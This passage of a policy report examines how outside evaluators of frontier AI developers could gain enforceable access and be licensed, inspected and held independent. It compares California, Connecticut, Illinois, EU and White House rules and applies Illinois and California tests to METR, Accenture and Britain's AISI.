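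The neutral reader would be the most valuable addition to METR's November terms. The reader could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, or a scientist whom both sides trust. Anthropic would show the reader each passage it wanted to remove and explain how publishing it would help a competitor. The reader could approve the redaction, reject it or suggest vaguer wording, such as a range instead of an exact figure. The contract should set a deadline of a week or two, because the findings would be out of date after a long argument. Developers may well resist giving an outsider the final say over their secrets. Even a reader who could only advise would be useful, as long as the evaluator could publish how many redactions the reader thought unjustified.

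A contract could also make access harder to revoke. Gyges complains that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such an agreement might require three months' notice, a payment for leaving early and continued access to records the team had already started to examine. Anthropic could still leave, but only openly and at some cost. This seems a realistic demand for an organisation with METR's reputation, since refusing would embarrass a developer that has promised outside scrutiny.

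Contracts are limited because the developer has to agree to them. A developer with something serious to hide can refuse, or offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then hire a worse one. The public is not a party to the contract and generally can't enforce it. Contracts also lack the penalties that deter people from lying to a government inspector. METR could say that Anthropic had dropped the check on its computing power, but it could not make Anthropic do the check.

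Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A committee could then read the evidence behind METR's conclusions without revealing it to competitors. That would be a sensible use of legal power, because the committee can already see from METR's table what to ask for. But a subpoena would produce the evidence only once, and members of Congress would still need experts to interpret it. Continuous access to an unwilling developer would require a law obliging it to admit evaluators.

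## Licensing and checking the evaluators

A law that required developers to give evaluators access would also have to define who counts as an evaluator. At present, anyone can set up as an AI evaluator without approval from a public body.

Designation is a public authority's decision that an organisation may do a particular kind of work. Accreditation is an expert body's judgement that an organisation is competent and follows a published standard. The accreditor can be outside government. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees through peer review. Inspection is a check of finished work, such as the PCAOB's reviews of financial audits.

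AI evaluators face little licensing or checking so far, and nobody regularly inspects their work. California and Connecticut passed laws on designating evaluators in 2026, but California has until 2028 to write its criteria. Bodies that certify how a company manages its AI can be accredited under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, but that accreditation would be poor evidence that a body could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

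### The rules in force or on the way

| Rule | Who decides that an evaluator is fit | Must developers use one? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors only register | No | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A state department | No | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Yes, every year | From 1 January 2028 |
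| EU code of practice | The developer | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| White House accord | The developer | Promised, with no penalty | 31 December 2026 |

Under an early version of California's SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have appointed private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If a certified model harmed someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators dropped both ideas, and the governor signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026.

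Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. It has to consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is operationally independent of the company it assesses. That company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Reasons for suspension include lapses in cybersecurity, so security incidents like METR's could lead to an IVO's suspension. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

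The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers will gain from easy criteria. Evaluators should try to take part too.

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, covers auditors who check whether companies comply with state law. It would not cover most of METR's work, but it would probably cover an audit of whether a developer followed the safety framework that California requires. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can register without a test of competence by paying a fee and supplying its name, the laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure.

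The rules on conduct are stricter. Nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, which would have excluded the METR team member who was in talks with Anthropic. An auditor can't check controls that it designed, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule, so auditors can negotiate for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

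Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. The state accountancy board would investigate complaints about these accountants, though it has far more experience with accounting than with AI.

Connecticut is running a pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, and a public policy institute will evaluate the programme and recommend what to do next (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The governor signed it into law on 2 June as part of a broader bill (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. Fathom, the main organisation promoting IVOs, quotes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's description of a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts check them, and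 companies volunteer because they benefit from being verified. With at most five IVOs and no duty to use them, the pilot may attract mainly companies that expect to pass, so the evaluation should also count the companies that considered taking part and decided not to.

### Illinois

Only Illinois requires outside audits. Its law, SB 315, was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

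The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act by publishing a safety framework, following it and reporting its risk assessments. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. A company could therefore pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

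Under the senate's version, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor's report must cover the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and, as far as it safely can, describe and justify what it removed. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. Brundage and colleagues prefer a stronger arrangement, in which regulators sometimes read the whole report.

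Illinois requires audits of AI developers but appoints nobody to approve the auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* identifies who approves them as the question the law leaves unanswered. The developer will have to judge whether its own auditor is competent, at least until someone challenges the choice.

### Europe and Washington

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Companies that signed the code's safety chapter agreed to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one that is already acceptably safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of such a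 search is a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models and keep information secure, but the developer decides who meets these requirements. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, developers may often be able to use the second exception.

The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a developer can't choose those experts. Its designated testers, called notified bodies, assess certain high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, but not general-purpose models.

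Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September and agreed to its first deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, and that there is no penalty for being late. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, with minimum standards due by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

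This is the wrong order, because the companies will choose their auditors up to a month before they have standards to audit against, and each can pick a firm that seems unlikely to ask for strict ones. Four weeks is also very little time to negotiate the kind of access terms METR's work depended on. Kalkar and colleagues think that this kind of self-regulation could make independent verification less valuable.

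Federal legislation might eventually replace these promises. Kalkar and colleagues describe a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which CAISI, the US government's evaluation institute, would license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. The IVOs could be sued only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license the IVOs. Transformer reported in December that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. Neither proposal is law. If Congress acts, Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal audit rule in place of its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

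CAISI tests models itself. Kalkar and colleagues think a body that licenses evaluators should not also run evaluations, because it would then be supervising its competitors and perhaps its partners.

### Plans, access and "insufficient evidence"

A licence shows that an organisation was fit to do the work when it applied. Someone still has to check what the organisation does afterwards, and Kalkar and colleagues propose several ways to do this.

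The evaluator would record a plan before testing, naming the question, the system version, the people the system affects, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. It could change the plan if it documented why. Its report would separate the planned tests from anything it tried after seeing the data. Active Site's trial largely worked this way, and readers can tell that the estimate pooling all the tasks came afterwards. An incident investigation is harder to plan. In their investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues kept revising their account as new transcripts arrived. For that kind of work, it makes more sense to fix the questions in advance and leave the methods open.

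The plan would also list the records the evaluator needs, and the oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Under this system, METR could have appealed when Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divided its computing power.

If an evaluator never receives the evidence it needs, it should be able to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise a company might do better by withholding a damaging record than by handing it over. Kalkar and colleagues cite audits of an algorithm used by Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside developer for its data and failed to provide complete and timely records, which delayed the audits.

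An evaluator could also report "insufficient evidence" just to avoid offending anyone. Kalkar and colleagues want this finding to be well supported, and the evaluator should at least have to name the record or test that would have settled the question. The finding also needs a consequence; for example, a law could forbid the evaluated company from advertising that it had passed.

### Proof that a method works

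An evaluator can follow its plan and still use a test that doesn't measure what people think it does. In forensic science, reviewers have assessed how much evidence supports particular techniques and what their limits are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. Kalkar and colleagues want research institutes and standards bodies to run similar checks on AI evaluations and share the materials.

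OpenAI's o3 beat most experts on a set of virology questions. A regulator might reasonably have approved those questions as a measure of how much AI helps novices, but Active Site's trial then gave little support for using them that way.

Righetti's plan to check the faster benchmarks against regular trials would provide this kind of proof in biology. Loss of control has no comparable outcome that evaluators could safely produce and check against. Evaluators of that risk should disclose that they have no validated method, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, and present their conclusion as a judgement.

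### Inspecting and repeating the work

The oversight body would inspect a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, the highest-stakes evaluations and those that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion lacked support would have to pay for a new analysis, and one that failed repeatedly could not take on more work.

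Random sampling works less well when there is little to sample. If an evaluator has produced $N$ reports, $d$ of them deficient, and the inspector examines $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one bad report is

$$1 - \binom{N-d}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

METR lists 15 model evaluation reports. If two of an organisation's 15 reports were deficient, an inspector who examined three, the same share as Gujarat's rechecks, would have a 37% chance of finding at least one of the two. The inspector would have to examine eight for an 80% chance. The threat of inspection should still make evaluators more careful, but with so few reports it would be safer to inspect every important one.

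A second body could also repeat a study. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, if a company disputes a finding, another licensed evaluator that took no part in the original study should give an opinion, paid for from the compulsory fund's reserve. Unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record.

Two honestly run studies can easily disagree. Active Site's trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If AI did double the odds and two teams each ran that trial, the chance that exactly one would find a significant effect is $2 \times 0.36 \times 0.64$, or about 46%. An inspector should therefore compare the two estimates and their margins of error, rather than treat a difference in significance as proof that the first team made a mistake.

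Some of this can start without a law. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. Insurers are the most promising funders, because they lose money if they rely on a bad audit. In the longer term, Brundage and colleagues would let their "auditor of auditors" withdraw accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

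### Three evaluators take the test

Illinois has the most concrete test of who may audit a frontier developer. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. These requirements come from the senate's text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same tests of competence and financial interest in the final act.

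The table applies these tests, and one from California, to METR, to Accenture as an auditor of Anthropic, and to Britain's AISI. The answers are judgements, because no court or agency has yet interpreted either law.

| Test | METR | Accenture | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with frontier safety experts (Illinois) | Pass | Pass, through Faculty | Pass |
| Accepted auditing standards (Illinois) | Doubtful | Probably pass | Doubtful |
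| No financial interest (Illinois) | Probably pass | Unclear | Pass |
| Payment independent of result (Illinois) | Pass | Pass, if the contract sets ordinary fees | Pass |
| No relationship likely to impair independence (California AB 1405) | Arguable | Probably fail | Pass |

METR has the technical knowledge, but it would need to hire people who have checked internal controls against a law, which is a different skill from measuring a model's abilities. It takes no fees from developers. It is unclear whether free tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars count as a "financial interest", because the senate's version doesn't define the term. The phrase usually suggests shares or a stake in profits, so the tokens probably wouldn't disqualify METR. If METR kept refusing fees, its donors would be paying for audits that the law requires of some very rich companies.

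Accenture has the staff and experience to review a large company's controls. Illinois allows Anthropic to pay it even very large fees, since an ordinary fee is not a forbidden interest. Their joint investment in a centre for designing products with Claude is a problem because it looks much more like a shared stake. California's test is broader and includes business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that test for Anthropic while it sells Claude to its own clients. It might be a good auditor of a developer with which it did less business.

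AISI does best on the tests about money but may still be unable to serve as an auditor. Illinois requires a developer to "retain" its auditor, and a British government institute is unlikely to offer itself for hire to check compliance with an American state's law. The definition of an AI auditor in California's SB 813 lists people, partnerships, universities, nonprofits and corporations but doesn't mention government agencies. The tests also ignore political pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments regulate companies on which they also depend for their operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

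Illinois's financial test therefore does little to distinguish between the three. It would catch an auditor that owned Anthropic shares, but it could miss the free tokens, the political pressure, and perhaps Accenture's business with Claude. A better rule would require the auditor to publish everything of value it receives from the developer or earns from the developer's products, and would cap the total.

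The most practical auditor for Illinois may be a partnership in which an accounting firm checks the controls and METR or a similar body judges whether the safety tests are real tests. Kalkar and colleagues would allow such a consortium as long as one member remained accountable for the whole audit.

### Licensing too early

Industry groups argue that the states have moved too soon. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million even though frontier model auditing had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. BSA, which represents software companies, objected to SB 813, arguing that designation could favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field matures.

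Both groups have an interest in delay, but BSA's point is good. If a regulator had required METR's original time horizon tasks, evaluators might still be using the faulty ones that METR later removed. An official method is slow to change, and organisations that have built a business on it will defend it.

NetChoice's objection is weaker against the law Illinois actually passed. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run even if the science of AI risk is unsettled. The unsettled science matters more when the auditor has to judge whether those were the right tests, which the act largely avoids requiring.

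Kalkar and colleagues answer the objection with a staged approach. For now, the authority would check only what it can verify: technical knowledge, knowledge of the field in which people use the system, and documented quality control. A small organisation could meet the last requirement with detailed protocols and declarations of interest, without a compliance department. Each designation would cover a defined kind of work, so an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors could not test hacking ability. The authority would require particular methods only after someone had shown that they worked.

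Some historical evidence supports this approach. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations and found that nearly all began as one rule at one point. Banking supervision started as an agreement among the banks and later became law. But the study covers only mechanisms that survived, so it can't show how many voluntary arrangements failed.

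The state timetables are also staged, though not in a sensible order. Illinois's audits start on the day California's criteria are due, and California's register may open a year after that. Officials writing the criteria and developers looking for auditors is a more likely picture of 2027 than "the year of the AI audit" predicted by Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum (quoted in MLex, 2026).

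A staged system can also get stuck at its first stage, because organisations that qualified under easy rules will have an incentive to oppose harder ones. California could prevent this by reviving an idea from the early version of SB 813 and making every designation expire after three years. An IVO would then have to qualify again under the standards in force at the time.
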